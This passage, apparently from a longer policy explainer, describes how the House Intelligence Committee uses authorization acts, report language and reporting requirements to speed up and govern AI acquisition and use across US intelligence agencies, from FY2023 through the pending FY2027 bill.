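# How the House Intelligence Committee oversees the purchase and use of artificial intelligence by US intelligence agencies

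## How does the committee oversee AI work that is largely secret?

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (HPSCI) oversees US intelligence agencies for the House of Representatives. It also writes the House version of the Intelligence Authorization Act, the yearly law that authorizes intelligence spending and sets policy for the agencies. Its counterpart is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Since its bill for fiscal year (FY) 2023, the House committee has used the act to make the agencies buy and use artificial intelligence faster, and to make them name officials and adopt rules that keep its use accountable. Fiscal years start on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so FY2027 began on October 1, 2026.

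The intelligence community consists of 18 government organizations, which the law calls elements. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and writes analysis for the president and other officials. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) makes maps and interprets satellite and aerial imagery. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), led by the Director (DNI), coordinates the community.

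Agencies that collect intelligence gather far more text, sound and imagery than their staff can examine, and AI can translate it, sort it and pick out what a person should review. The stakes are higher when AI helps choose targets and carry out lethal strikes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) proposes that the DNI review how the intelligence community uses AI tools for this.

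The share of the intelligence budget that goes to AI is secret. In April 2026, the DNI disclosed a request of $81.9 billion for FY2027 for the National Intelligence Program, the larger of the two budgets that the committee oversees. The other, the Military Intelligence Program, pays for tactical intelligence for the armed forces. The NSA and NGA receive money from both. Except for a few small accounts, the breakdown of both budgets is secret.

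### The committee's tools

The committee's most familiar tools are hearings and briefings. On March 26, 2025, for example, it held an open and a closed hearing on the intelligence community's annual assessment of worldwide threats. Members who run out of time, or want more data, send the agency questions for the record. Agencies have evidently been slow to answer. The committee's report *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) directs them to reply within 60 days unless the committee agrees that circumstances justify a delay.

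The authorization bill is a stronger tool because the provisions that survive in it become law. Congress can use it to create a post, forbid a product or set a deadline. The bill can also permit an activity and set the amount that Congress approves for it, but the money itself comes from separate appropriations bills, which other committees handle. For FY2027, that means the defense appropriations bill, which provides nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community together, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The Senate committee's text of the bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), shows that it was still a draft awaiting markup in mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. The agencies can therefore receive less for AI models than the intelligence committee approved.

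Much of the detailed instruction to agencies is in report language rather than in the bill itself. Report language is the part of a committee's report that explains the bill and directs agencies to take specific actions. In its FY2026 report, the House Intelligence Committee ordered a briefing from the Secretary of Defense, by February 18, 2026, on the official who independently oversees military intelligence. An earlier law had written that official's role into statute, and the committee wanted to know whether the official had access to all the information the job requires.

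The report's classified annex contains explanations, directions to the agencies, and the Schedule of Authorizations, which lists the amounts authorized. Section 102 of the bill incorporates the schedule into the act, so a spending line for an AI program can have the force of law even though the public may not see it. Any member of the House may read the annex on conditions that the committee sets. The appropriations committees and the president receive the schedule, which the president may publish only in narrow circumstances.

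Finally, Congress can require the agencies to submit reports or give notice of particular events. The FY2026 House bill would have required agency heads to tell the intelligence committees whenever the security review of an AI system ran past 60 days. The Senate Intelligence Committee's FY2027 bill went further, proposing recurring reports on any novel use of AI before the intelligence community deploys it. Advance notice is important in secret work because members can hardly ask about a program they have never heard of. But reports take up staff time, and when the House Intelligence Committee announced its FY2026 bill, it highlighted the removal of reporting requirements that it considered an unnecessary burden. Congress could require more notices about AI and still reduce the total number of reports, though the same small staffs would handle both.

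### How the FY2026 bill became law

The committee met on September 10, 2025 to mark up H.R. 5167, the House bill for FY2026. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on it. The meeting opened in public. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the committee's senior Democrat, then moved to close it because the discussion would endanger national security, and members agreed 25 to 0.

After the closed discussion, committee members returned to open session to consider amendments. Two Republican amendments passed by voice vote. Seven Democratic amendments each failed 12 to 14, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against. An eighth, which Joaquin Castro of Texas offered to the classified annex, failed 9 to 17, with three Democrats joining the majority. The committee then approved the whole bill by unanimous consent. Its list of votes gives each amendment's sponsor and how each member voted but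 omits the subject, so readers cannot tell whether any of the disagreement concerned AI.

The committee filed its report, House Report 119-389, on November 28, 2025, which left little time for the two intelligence committees to settle a common text. Congress usually passes the intelligence act as one division of the annual defense authorization act. The intelligence act became law in December 2025 as Division F of Public Law 119-60.

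Negotiation changed the House text considerably. The committee had written a title on open-source intelligence, which draws on public and commercially available material, but none of those reforms reached the final act, as Federal News Network reported in *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. Other provisions survived in some form. The House bill directed the DNI to have the Chinese AI application DeepSeek removed from the intelligence community's national security systems, and section 6604 of the act requires the removal of certain applications from such systems. An AI provision that the House committee approves unanimously may therefore still be dropped or changed.

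The two committees explained the final act in a joint explanatory statement, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. This document is what gives report language its hold on the agencies, and it works in steps:

- It has the same effect on how agencies carry out the act as a statement from a conference committee, the formal body in which the two chambers reconcile their bills.
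- It incorporates the unclassified directions in both committees' reports, and the executive branch "shall comply with" them.
- A single agreed annex replaces the two committees' earlier classified directions on the programs in the spending schedule.

The 60-day limit on answering questions originally came only from the House committee's report. When the joint statement incorporated that report, the limit became an instruction from both committees to the executive branch.

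An instruction in a committee report is still weaker than a statute. The two committees claim the status of law for the classified schedule but not for report language. An agency that ignores such an instruction probably breaks no law, but it risks harder questions at the next hearing, a smaller authorization, or a statutory requirement in the following year's bill.

The wording also varies in force. Section 6602 of the act requires the head of each element of the intelligence community to track and evaluate the performance of its AI. In the joint explanatory statement, the committees added that they "are of the view" that this should include testing in real-world conditions and, where the information is readily available, records of where training data came from. Elsewhere in the statement they use the stronger word "direct".

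### Where the tools fall short

Agencies can fail to act even when a statute requires it. The FY2025 act required the DNI and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group to collect lessons from the war in Ukraine. About a year later, the two committees complained in the joint explanatory statement that the group did not exist and that the intelligence community had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". They ordered the group again, this time within 30 days of the new act, with a briefing within 60 days. They acknowledged that other efforts across the executive branch might serve the same purpose.

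The case does not involve AI, but it is sobering for anyone counting on the act's AI provisions, because many of them also instruct the DNI to create something or issue guidance by a certain date. Here both committees wanted the requirement met and the law was explicit, yet the agencies neither complied nor explained why. One case cannot show how common such lapses are, but it does show that a provision's enactment is poor evidence that agencies have complied with it.

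Staffing may be part of the problem. ODNI must write much of the community-wide AI guidance that Congress asks for, but Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, cut its staff by about 40% in 2025, according to *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

The committee doubts that it has been given a full account of the agencies' spending. In its FY2027 bill, it found that a "significant" amount of the intelligence community's funding does not appear in the budget documents that Congress receives, and that the agencies report too little about this money during the year. The bill would require agency leaders to give Congress the full and accurate cost of every program, project and activity in the National Intelligence Program. When the committee approved the bill, it said the bill would also prohibit the agencies from concealing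 financial information from the two intelligence committees.

The law has also required intelligence agencies to produce audited financial statements since 2014. Only one element has ever obtained a clean opinion, meaning that auditors accepted its accounts without reservation, according to the bill, as reported by Federal News Network. The year before that bill, the committee had pressed the Defense Intelligence Agency in particular to pass its audit by the end of FY2026. A failed audit means that an agency's records cannot support its figures, not necessarily that money was stolen or wasted. Without reliable records, it is hard to establish what any particular spending bought, including spending on AI.

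This weakness matters for AI because the committee says the FY2027 bill would "significantly" increase funding for access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available. The unclassified text gives no amount, so the public has to rely on the committee to track the money. The committee has said in writing that it cannot track all of it.

To strengthen oversight from within, the bill would give the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who investigates fraud, waste and misconduct, the same law enforcement powers as inspectors general of cabinet departments. Crawford has pushed for the change with Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The current inspector general, Christopher Fox, supports it. In a statement for a closed meeting on June 24, 2026, Fox argued that the lack of these powers has limited oversight, and that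 an inspector general who had them during earlier periods of abuse could have found misconduct sooner, preserved evidence and protected whistleblowers.

Section 308 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would establish that the DNI has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. The summary of that section does not mention the inspector general, who sits within ODNI, so it may be compatible with the proposal to give the inspector general police powers. Negotiators would still have to distinguish the inspector general's powers from the Director's.

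### The FY2027 bill and the new majority

The FY2027 bill had not become law by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), H.R. 9624, dates from July 9. The committee approved it in a closed markup on July 20. Its Senate counterpart, S. 4615, reached the Senate calendar with a report on August 5.

The annual defense bill, the usual vehicle, is also late. The House passed its FY2027 defense authorization act, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Calvert-led priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the annual defense bill was still on a long list of unfinished work on November 30, with less than three weeks of sessions left and a December 11 deadline to avoid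 a government shutdown. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapse, and the new committees would have to start again.

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and Himes will replace Crawford as the committee's chairman in January. Crawford said in 2025 that past authorization acts had often been "a rubber stamp" for the agencies. Reuters reported that the Republican-run Congress had done little to scrutinize the agencies in the two years since President Trump returned to office, and Himes promised that this would change.

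The new chairman's first priorities are to examine the firing of intelligence officers, political pressure on analysts and covert activity abroad. He also intends to examine the administration's dealings with defense and intelligence contractors. In a September letter to an industry group, he called some of those dealings "nakedly corrupt", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Top House Democrat Vows Probe of Intel Contractors* (2026). Himes did not single out AI in the Reuters interview. But private companies make the leading AI models, so an inquiry into how the agencies choose and pay their contractors could easily extend to their AI contracts.

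## Why does the committee think agencies buy AI too slowly, and what has it changed?

The House Intelligence Committee thinks that intelligence agencies buy AI under rules and budgets that were designed for slower technology and that shut out many of the companies best placed to supply it. Its main change became law in December 2022, when the FY2023 act gave every intelligence agency a more flexible way to pay for research and prototypes. The committee's later bills proposed larger deals for one agency, a ban on a Chinese product and more money for frontier models.

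*Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*, a House Intelligence Committee report, contains the fullest statement of the problem. The committee's subcommittee on strategic technologies, chaired by Himes, spent 18 months on it. The full committee approved the report by voice vote and released it on October 6, 2020 (Office of Rep. Jim Himes, 2020).

House Report 117-546, the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), makes the same complaints, this time alongside legislation. Most of them appear in "sense of Congress" passages, which express an opinion but don't require anyone to act. In one, the committee acknowledged "pockets of success" with AI but worried that its use had not spread and still lagged behind industry.

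### Where purchases stall

Congress causes some of the delay. It provides money for fixed purposes and periods, and agencies cannot use research and development funds to maintain a working program. These divisions suit software poorly because developers keep changing it after people start using it. The subcommittee wanted a single budget category covering a program's research, production and maintenance. It also blamed government shutdowns, stopgap funding and Congress's habit of publicly rebuking agencies when a program fails, which makes officials wary of anything uncertain. The intelligence committee can do little on its own to change the budget rules, because the appropriations committees control the money.

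These rules help explain why a successful prototype may never reach its intended users. Research money paid for the prototype, but wider use requires a different kind of funding, which someone must have requested in advance. The FY2023 House bill was meant to give such projects a place in the budget before their research funding ran out. It also directed agencies to guard against conflicts of interest, because the office judging a new tool may already run a program that the tool would replace.

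Security requirements are a further obstacle for small companies. Secret work usually has to take place in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for highly classified material. Building one and getting it approved is slow and expensive, and a young company may have to pay for it before earning anything from the government. Its staff also need security clearances, and its software needs a separate security approval before it can run on an agency's network. The committee said some firms were spending scarce money on consultants just to guide them through the process.

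The subcommittee reported that the average time for a Top Secret clearance had fallen from 411 days to 79 by 2020. Two years later, the House bill still called for a plan to bring the wait for technology companies' employees below 60 days.

Agencies' contracting staff and lawyers add to the delay when they stick to the procedures they know. The subcommittee found that they often avoided other transaction authority because it was unfamiliar. This authority lets agencies make research and prototype agreements outside most ordinary contracting rules. In 2022, the committee added that agencies too often ordered custom products when they could have adapted something already on the market.

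The diagnosis is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from the Defense Department. The subcommittee relied on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, and on Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. Kessel Run's first project cost an estimated $2.2 million and saved several million dollars a week. The subcommittee thought that the intelligence community had these software problems "to a lesser extent", partly because the NSA has long written its own software. The community also had access to young companies through In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit it funds to invest in them. Nearly 70% of In-Q-Tel's investments had produced something that intelligence users tested in the field, though field testing falls short of regular use.

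The committee was evidently legislating without basic figures needed to judge whether the agencies themselves buy too slowly. In 2020, the subcommittee asked for a yearly report on how the agencies used other transactions. In the 2022 bill, the committee asked how many small technology companies had supplied the agencies in each of the previous five years, and how often companies had turned down government work because of clearance problems.

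### How an other transaction works

An ordinary federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. An agency defines what it needs, researches the market for an existing product, and usually invites competing offers. The contract includes many standard clauses. An agency that has bought only a prototype often needs to hold a second competition before it can buy the finished product.

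An other transaction is legally not a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, so most of that rulebook does not apply. Under the authority now in the U.S. Congress' *National Security Act of 1947* (1947), which the FY2023 act amended, the process works like this:

1. The DNI delegates the authority to the head of each element. That person passes it on, where practicable, to the official who decides on research or on putting its results to use.
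2. The agency and the company negotiate an agreement for research or a prototype, with more freedom to set their own terms.
3. The company builds the prototype and the agency tries it.
4. If the agency wants the product on a larger scale, it can award the same company a production contract without the usual new competition, provided that the deal meets certain conditions.

The conditions include those that already apply to the Defense Department. The intelligence agency must also consult the people who will use the product and document a survey of comparable products. For software, it must give users a way to send feedback and make sure the product can work with other government and commercial systems. The company must supply the latest commercial version that meets security requirements, along with timely updates.

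Section 511 of the House bill set no dollar limit, but it allowed prototype deals only with emerging technology companies that had fewer than 1,000 employees, which would have ruled out Google. The enacted text, section 6711 of the FY2023 act, has no such employee limit but includes a $75 million figure, and public explanations of that figure conflict.

According to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Fact Sheet on Fiscal Year 2023 Intelligence Authorization Act*, the act "authorizes $75 million" for the DNI to use on such deals. The statute instead sets a limit, permitting transactions "of amounts not to exceed $75,000,000", but does not specify whether the limit applies to each transaction or to all of them together.

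The $75 million is more naturally read as a ceiling on each transaction, because the amount describes the transactions and the statute names no period over which a total would run. If it were a total, 18 organizations would have to share it indefinitely. On either reading, the provision limits what agencies may do with the money in their budgets and does not give them any more.

### The rest of the FY2023 package

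At least four other purchasing ideas from the House bill also reached the final act, in Title LXVII:

- **Moving prototypes into production (section 6713).** The House wanted the CIA, NSA, NGA, ODNI and the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites, each to pick at least five promising small-business projects a year. Each project would have had its own heading in the multiyear budget plan. The enacted version is a pilot program for what the law calls Emerging Technology Transition Projects.
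- **Shared secure facilities (section 6715).** The DNI and the Secretary of Defense must plan how to give small and medium-sized technology companies more access to SCIFs. The House bill suggested that companies might use them free at first and pay more as their contracts lengthened.
- **A new innovation office (section 6722).** The law calls for a study of whether the intelligence community should set up "ICWERX", modeled partly on AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation organization.
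- **Training (section 6732).** Contracting officials and senior leaders must learn more about emerging technologies. The House had also proposed a permanent group of experts in software and acquisition to help agencies that lacked them.

These measures address the right obstacles, but they are modest. They include only a plan for a shared facility where companies could do secret work, and only a study of an innovation office. Of the five enacted measures, other transaction authority most clearly changed what agencies may do.

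Section 512 of the House bill would also put an office in every element within two years to help smaller technology companies through the contracting process. Section 515 would enforce the existing rule that agencies look for commercial products first, and reward acquisition staff for following it. Section 517 proposed a review of every element's software to find outdated systems, with a fresh assessment within 60 days of each new or renewed technology contract. Section 516 dealt with measuring whether employees used the AI products their agency had bought.

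### What the later bills added

The FY2024 and FY2025 acts left the $75 million ceiling in place. By then the National Security Act also gave agencies another way to avoid ordinary purchasing rules, by allowing the DNI to let an element use some of the CIA's special acquisition powers. The head of the element must explain in writing why its other powers are insufficient, and certify that the mission would suffer without the exception or measurably improve with it. The DNI must then notify the intelligence committees. Only purchases that get more than half their money from the National Intelligence Program qualify, and permission for a whole class of purchases normally lasts no more than three years.

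The committee's FY2026 bill proposed raising the ceiling on other transactions to $500 million, but only for the National Reconnaissance Office. Satellites cost far more than most software, so a limit that is ample for an AI prototype could be too low for a satellite project. The proposal also supports reading the $75 million figure as a ceiling on deal size rather than an amount of funding, because it would change the size of the deals the office may sign.

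Section 6604 of the final act took up the same bill's proposal to remove DeepSeek. An application is fairly easy to delete once somebody has found it, but it is harder to tell whether a contractor has built its own product on a Chinese model, because some of those models are free to download. Agencies that buy more commercial AI will therefore have to ask more questions about what it is built on, which takes time.

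The House Intelligence Committee's proposed FY2027 bill would provide extra money for frontier models to support intelligence and cyber missions. This reflects a change in what the agencies are trying to buy. In 2022, the committee wanted to bring in small companies that struggled to start doing business with the agencies. Frontier models come from a few companies with far more money and staff, so an agency that wants the best available model has little choice of supplier.

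### The case against buying faster

Contracting rules are slow partly because they are meant to prevent favoritism and waste. If an agency can go straight from a prototype to a production contract, a company that wins a small early deal may get a large one that nobody else had a chance to bid for. This matters more in intelligence than in most of government because competition is one of the few checks on the price of a secret purchase. Journalists and rival companies can seldom point out that the agency paid too much.

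The subcommittee recommended flexible funds that agencies could spend over several years as needs arose. It acknowledged that agencies had mismanaged such funds and that members of Congress sometimes called them "slush funds", so it proposed requiring agencies to notify Congress and get approval before using the money.

The committee's laws and bills take a similar approach to AI purchases. ODNI must report to the intelligence and appropriations committees at least annually on its other transaction agreements, including their number, participants, purposes and amounts. Section 515 of the FY2023 House bill proposed requiring agencies to notify the intelligence committees in writing 45 days before signing a contract for custom-built AI, and to explain why no commercial product would do. The notice would deliberately slow some purchases to push agencies toward existing products.

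Reports to Congress are useful only if members read them and can trust the figures. The law does not require ODNI to publish its yearly report, so outsiders cannot tell whether other transactions save time, bring in new companies or cost more than ordinary contracts. Some elements still fail to obtain a clean audit, which is a reason for caution but not direct evidence about the prices they pay for AI.

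Buying commercial products also makes agencies depend on the companies that sell them. The 2020 report gives two examples, which the subcommittee presented as signs of mistrust between the government and the technology industry. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Twitter, which owned 5% of Dataminr, told the company to stop a trial that gave intelligence agencies analyzed feeds of public posts.

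Updates are another source of dependence. The law's requirement to use the latest commercial version makes sense for most software, since old versions contain security holes. But a new version of an AI model can do worse at a task the agency has already tested, even if it is better overall, so an agency that accepts every update promptly also has to test each one without delay.

The committee is trying to reduce dependence by making products easier to combine, share and replace. It does this partly through the interoperability condition on production deals and partly through section 6602 of the FY2026 act, which is now law. Subsections (b) to (d) cover reusing AI systems across the intelligence community, sharing code and model weights, and drawing up standard contract terms. If the NGA has paid for a system that sorts images, for example, another agency with similar images should not have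 to buy it again. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without its maker. Standard terms can settle in advance what a company may do with the government's data and what the agency keeps when the contract ends.

These provisions will probably help most with systems that companies build specially for the government. Companies that sell frontier models rarely hand over the weights, and an agency has limited power to make them do so. An agency that builds its daily work around such a model will still depend on the company's prices and willingness to keep serving intelligence agencies.

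## What keeps AI from being used once an agency has it?

An intelligence agency can own an AI tool for months before anyone uses it on real work. The tool may not be able to reach the data it needs, or its security review may take a long time. Even after approval, staff may ignore the tool without managers noticing. The House Intelligence Committee addressed these problems in sections 408 to 410 of its FY2026 bill. Only section 410, on measuring use, reached the final act's title on AI and other emerging technologies, and Congress weakened it before passage.

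### Data that agencies cannot combine

The government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage its release could do. It also puts some of the most sensitive material in compartments, each covering, for example, a particular method of collecting intelligence. An officer with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate permission to see what is in a compartment. Agencies keep material classified at different levels on separate networks.

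These barriers limit what a spy or a careless employee can give away, but they make AI harder to use. Suppose the NSA has recordings in a rare dialect and the CIA has expert translations of similar speech. A model trained on both might translate better than one trained on either, but the agencies may not be allowed to share their files. Computing capacity is divided too, because a model that handles Top Secret material has to run on machines approved for it. An agency therefore cannot rent more from an ordinary commercial cloud when demand rises.

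In its FY2023 bill, the House Intelligence Committee proposed that the DNI set policy and acquire what every agency needs, including training data, cloud storage, computing power and community-wide contracts for people to label data. Each agency would buy or build the applications for its own mission.

The same bill would have had ODNI's chief data officer review how agencies acquire, label, secure and share data. It exempted policies based on a law or executive order about collecting, using, keeping or passing on data. Those policies often keep data separate, so the officer could have done more about incompatible formats than about access. The officer would have had 60 days to notify the DNI and the intelligence committees of any policy that prevented the officer from doing the job.

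Part of this plan became law. The U.S. Code's *Additional responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for artificial intelligence policies* requires the DNI to set and periodically review policies on AI and its "associated data, frameworks, computing environments, and other enablers". Setting these policies does not itself provide computers or give one agency access to another's files.

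Congress has since extended the DNI's task. Section 7513 of the FY2024 act added a subsection to this law, according to the U.S. Code. The FY2026 act then required the DNI to apply the policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments. An agency therefore cannot exempt a commercial model on a classified network from the rules just because the public can also use it.

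Old software is another obstacle because new tools may not be able to exchange data with it. Section 6718 of the FY2023 act requires new information systems to be compatible with technologies such as AI and encourages agencies to retire outdated systems, according to *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6718*, an entry in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

### Training models on secrets

Section 408 of the House Intelligence Committee's FY2026 bill would have gone further than the earlier measures by giving the President 180 days to issue or update policies for the whole intelligence community on using classified information to train or refine AI models. The policies were to make as much data usable as practicable, including data at the most sensitive levels, while protecting it from unauthorized use and complying with existing law. They would have covered only models for the agencies'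 own use, not companies' public products.

The committee probably assigned the task to the President because no intelligence official controls all the data. Several of the largest agencies belong to the Defense Department. The section's title, which begins "Harmonizing policies", also implies that agencies were following different rules.

The main objection is that a model trained on compartmented material may reveal it to people who lack access to the compartment. An ordinary database can check a reader's permissions before it opens a document. Training removes that check because it combines patterns from many documents in the same set of weights, which carry no classification labels. An analyst might ask an innocent question and receive a detail from a compartment, or an answer that would make sense only if a particular secret source existed, and might not realize that the information was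 restricted.

Agencies can reduce this risk, but each method has a price:

- They can restrict a model to people cleared for everything in its training data. The more compartments the data covers, the fewer people may use the model.
- They can train a separate model for each compartment, which takes more computing power and gives up much of the benefit of combining data.
- They can keep sensitive documents out of training and let the model search them when someone asks a question, after the database has checked that person's permissions.

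Searching works well when the answer is in a particular document. It helps less when a model has to learn a skill, such as recognizing an unusual type of radar, because that takes many examples during training. Section 408 therefore had a reasonable aim, but its instruction to maximize data could have hindered wider use, because a model trained on nearly all the data might be safe to offer to very few people.

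A model trained on secrets from many agencies would also be an attractive target for theft. Congress has paid more attention to theft than to sharing data for training. The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) has only one section with AI in its title, which established the Artificial Intelligence Security Center within the NSA. The FY2026 act also directed the center to develop guidance on defending AI against theft by hostile states.

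Section 408 has no counterpart in Title LXVI, the AI title of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The title does include the measures on sharing code and model weights between agencies. It also calls for standards for secure computing environments, at one or more levels of classification, where agencies can test models before acquiring them. An agency could use such an environment to test how a model performs on classified material, but it would still need to know which classified material it may use for training.

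### Waiting for permission to run

Before a system can run on an agency's network, it needs an authorization to operate. To grant one, an official reviews the security evidence and formally accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The official has to answer for the decision if the system leaks data or lets an intruder in, which is a good reason to be careful but also leaves little incentive to hurry.

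The committee's FY2023 bill called these authorizations "essential" to security but blamed the process for long delays. It found that the government lacked an easy way to handle applications and enough staff to meet demand from commercial suppliers. Section 514 of the bill would have required the DNI, working with the Secretary of Defense, to produce a protocol within 180 days that did the following:

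- It would make agencies recognize one another's approvals, but only for systems that handle data at an equal or higher level of classification. An approval for a Secret system would not carry over to a Top Secret one.
- It would standardize the paperwork and create a joint online portal for applications and records.
- It would let a contractor update an approved system without applying again, and allow automated renewal and revocation.
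- It would address the shortage of people authorized to grant approvals, including through higher pay.

Mutual recognition is the most promising of these ideas because it removes repeated work but keeps the first review. The provision on updates is riskier for AI because a new model could go into use without a new application for approval.

Three years later, the committee was still trying to shorten the wait. Section 409 of the FY2026 bill would have required the DNI to issue guidance within 90 days on prioritizing reviews of AI. It would also have required that the intelligence committees be notified within seven days whenever an AI review passed 60 days. This notice requirement would have expired after five years.

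In this hypothetical example of how the dates would have worked, Congress had included section 409 in the FY2026 act, which the U.S. Code dates to December 18, 2025, and an agency had bought a tool for translating intercepted messages.

- March 18, 2026: The DNI's guidance is due, 90 days after the act.
- April 1: The agency opens its security review of the tool.
- May 31: The review reaches 60 days. The agency does not yet have to tell Congress.
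- June 1: The review passes 60 days, and the seven days for sending a notice begin.
- June 8: The notice is due.
- July 15: The agency approves the tool, 105 days after the review began.

The tool would have remained unavailable during the review, since section 409 did not set a deadline for finishing it or approve anything automatically. The section would have pressured agencies through embarrassment, because their heads would have had to report each slow case to the committees that authorize their spending, and members could have asked what was wrong.

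The section also left room for evasion. It did not define when a review begins, so an agency could have spent weeks checking that an application was complete before starting the count. The notice did not have to give a reason for the delay, so no one could have distinguished a shortage of reviewers from a serious flaw in the product without asking. Officials might also have rejected a difficult application on day 59, or approved it too quickly, to avoid sending a notice.

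Title LXVI has no equivalent to section 409. The committee has put its concern about delay on record, but the title does not require agencies to report slow reviews of AI.

### Measuring whether anyone uses it

The committee first tried to measure use one product at a time. Section 516 of its FY2023 bill would have required companies selling AI software to the agencies to provide a way to collect "user adoption metrics", which presumably include how many people use a product and how often. The committee expected this to encourage companies to include training and support instead of delivering only the application. The figures would also help an agency decide whether to turn a prototype into a larger program.

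The bill had a useful check on waste. It would have required the DNI to report on adoption every year for three years after a first report, and to justify keeping any product that received poor feedback or that an agency found too few people used.

Congress kept the idea but dropped those reports. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6717*, the enacted policy requires contracts to describe the expected use of a product and include a clear measure of success. Before an agency buys a product or continues using it, the agency's head must decide how to judge its success from adoption figures. The DNI may allow exceptions and had to send the policy to Congress, but the section does not require anyone to send Congress the adoption figures.

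Section 6721 of the same act took a broader approach. As ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (2022) sets out, it created three sources of information for the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees:

1. The official leading AI work in each element had 180 days to report on its efforts and on any money or powers it needed to adopt AI faster.
2. Inspectors general had two years, until December 23, 2024, to audit those efforts. They also had to assess how far each element had implemented the act's provisions on emerging technology, which include the policy on adoption metrics.
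3. The DNI must report yearly on the AI systems each element has adopted, its contracts with small and medium-sized technology companies, and the barriers that remain. The fourth and last of these reports is due by December 23, 2026.

The audits are potentially the most valuable because the auditors do not run the programs they examine. The law also required them to collect views separately from the people responsible for contracting, staffing, budgets and operations. The office that bought an AI program can think it is working well even when the analysts it was supposed to help find it useless.

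Section 410 of the FY2026 bill would have given ODNI, the CIA, the NSA, the NGA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Defense Intelligence Agency 270 days to start measuring the agency-wide adoption, integration and operational effect of emerging technologies, including AI. The measures would have had to cover safety and security, effectiveness and efficiency, and whether a technology made a mission riskier or more likely to succeed.

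The final version, section 6621, keeps the six agencies and the 270 days but omits the list of what they must measure. The agencies must assess the "success" of their efforts with the "most relevant" emerging technologies, but each has considerable freedom to choose which technologies to assess and how to judge success. The tracking that section 6602 requires covers safety and effectiveness, but an agency could satisfy section 6621 by reporting how widely staff use a tool, without showing that it improved their work.

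Neither version created a common measure. Each agency must use a single set of metrics internally, but its process may differ from the others'. If the CIA counted people who opened a tool once a month and the NSA counted daily users, the committee could follow each agency's use over time but could not tell which one used AI more. This compromise is sensible in some ways, since an agency that recruits spies needs different tools from one that interprets images. But a few shared figures, such as the number of regular users and the median approval time, would have made comparison possible.

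The agencies' metrics were due by September 14, 2026. Their briefings to the intelligence and appropriations committees are due by December 18.

### Open-source intelligence in the FY2027 bill

The committee's FY2027 bill would require an evaluation of how AI could be used in managing open-source collection, Federal News Network reported. Collection management means deciding which questions to pursue and which sources to use. AI might, for instance, find that one agency already holds a public document that another is about to buy.

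Open-source intelligence is a sensible place to start because it avoids some of the difficulty of training AI on secrets. Some difficulty remains because an agency's questions can reveal what it wants to know, even when the answers are public.

The bill would also require the DNI to tell Congress how much money and how many full-time staff the agencies devote to open-source intelligence. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) said when approving the bill that it would also reduce duplicated work and look for services that agencies could share. Members could use the staffing and spending figures to judge whether AI had let the agencies handle more material or had only added an expense, but this evaluation would not put any tool into use.

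### What the public can learn about use

None of these provisions requires the CIA, NSA, NGA or ODNI to publish how much it uses AI. The DNI's yearly reports should name the systems that each agency has adopted, but the DNI may classify the reports. The inspectors general brief congressional committees on their findings, and the agencies will brief them on their new metrics. Members of Congress may therefore have a detailed account of AI use in 2025 and 2026 that outsiders cannot check.

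Agencies can still choose to release figures on AI use, but those figures can mislead. A count of users may include people who tried a tool once. A count of projects treats a small experiment the same as a system that thousands of analysts depend on. Officials also have more reason to publicize tools that succeed than tools that go unused.

Even a reliably measured increase in AI use would be weak evidence of the committee's influence. AI models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, and agencies would have wanted them without instruction from Congress. Agency leaders, the White House and the Pentagon could also have pushed for their use. Legal requirements in Sections 408 and 409 cannot explain an increase in 2026, because Title LXVI includes neither section.

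The new metrics may not settle the matter either, because an agency that began measuring in September 2026 may have no comparable figure from before the committee's first AI provisions became law in 2022. Section 6621 also leaves out 12 of the 18 elements, which might otherwise have served as a comparison. Approval times before and after a rule change would be better evidence, if agencies recorded every review. The notices in section 409 would have covered only reviews that took more than 60 days.

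## Who answers for AI in the agencies, and under what rules?

The head of each intelligence agency answers for how its AI performs. A Chief AI Officer in each agency coordinates its AI work, and the Director of National Intelligence sets the policies that all 18 agencies share. Congress built this arrangement between 2022 and 2025, mostly by amending one section of the FY2023 act. The ethical standards come from principles that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2020. Neither the principles nor the later provisions set a penalty for ignoring them.

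### The 2020 principles

ODNI published its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* in July 2020. They commit the agencies to do six things:

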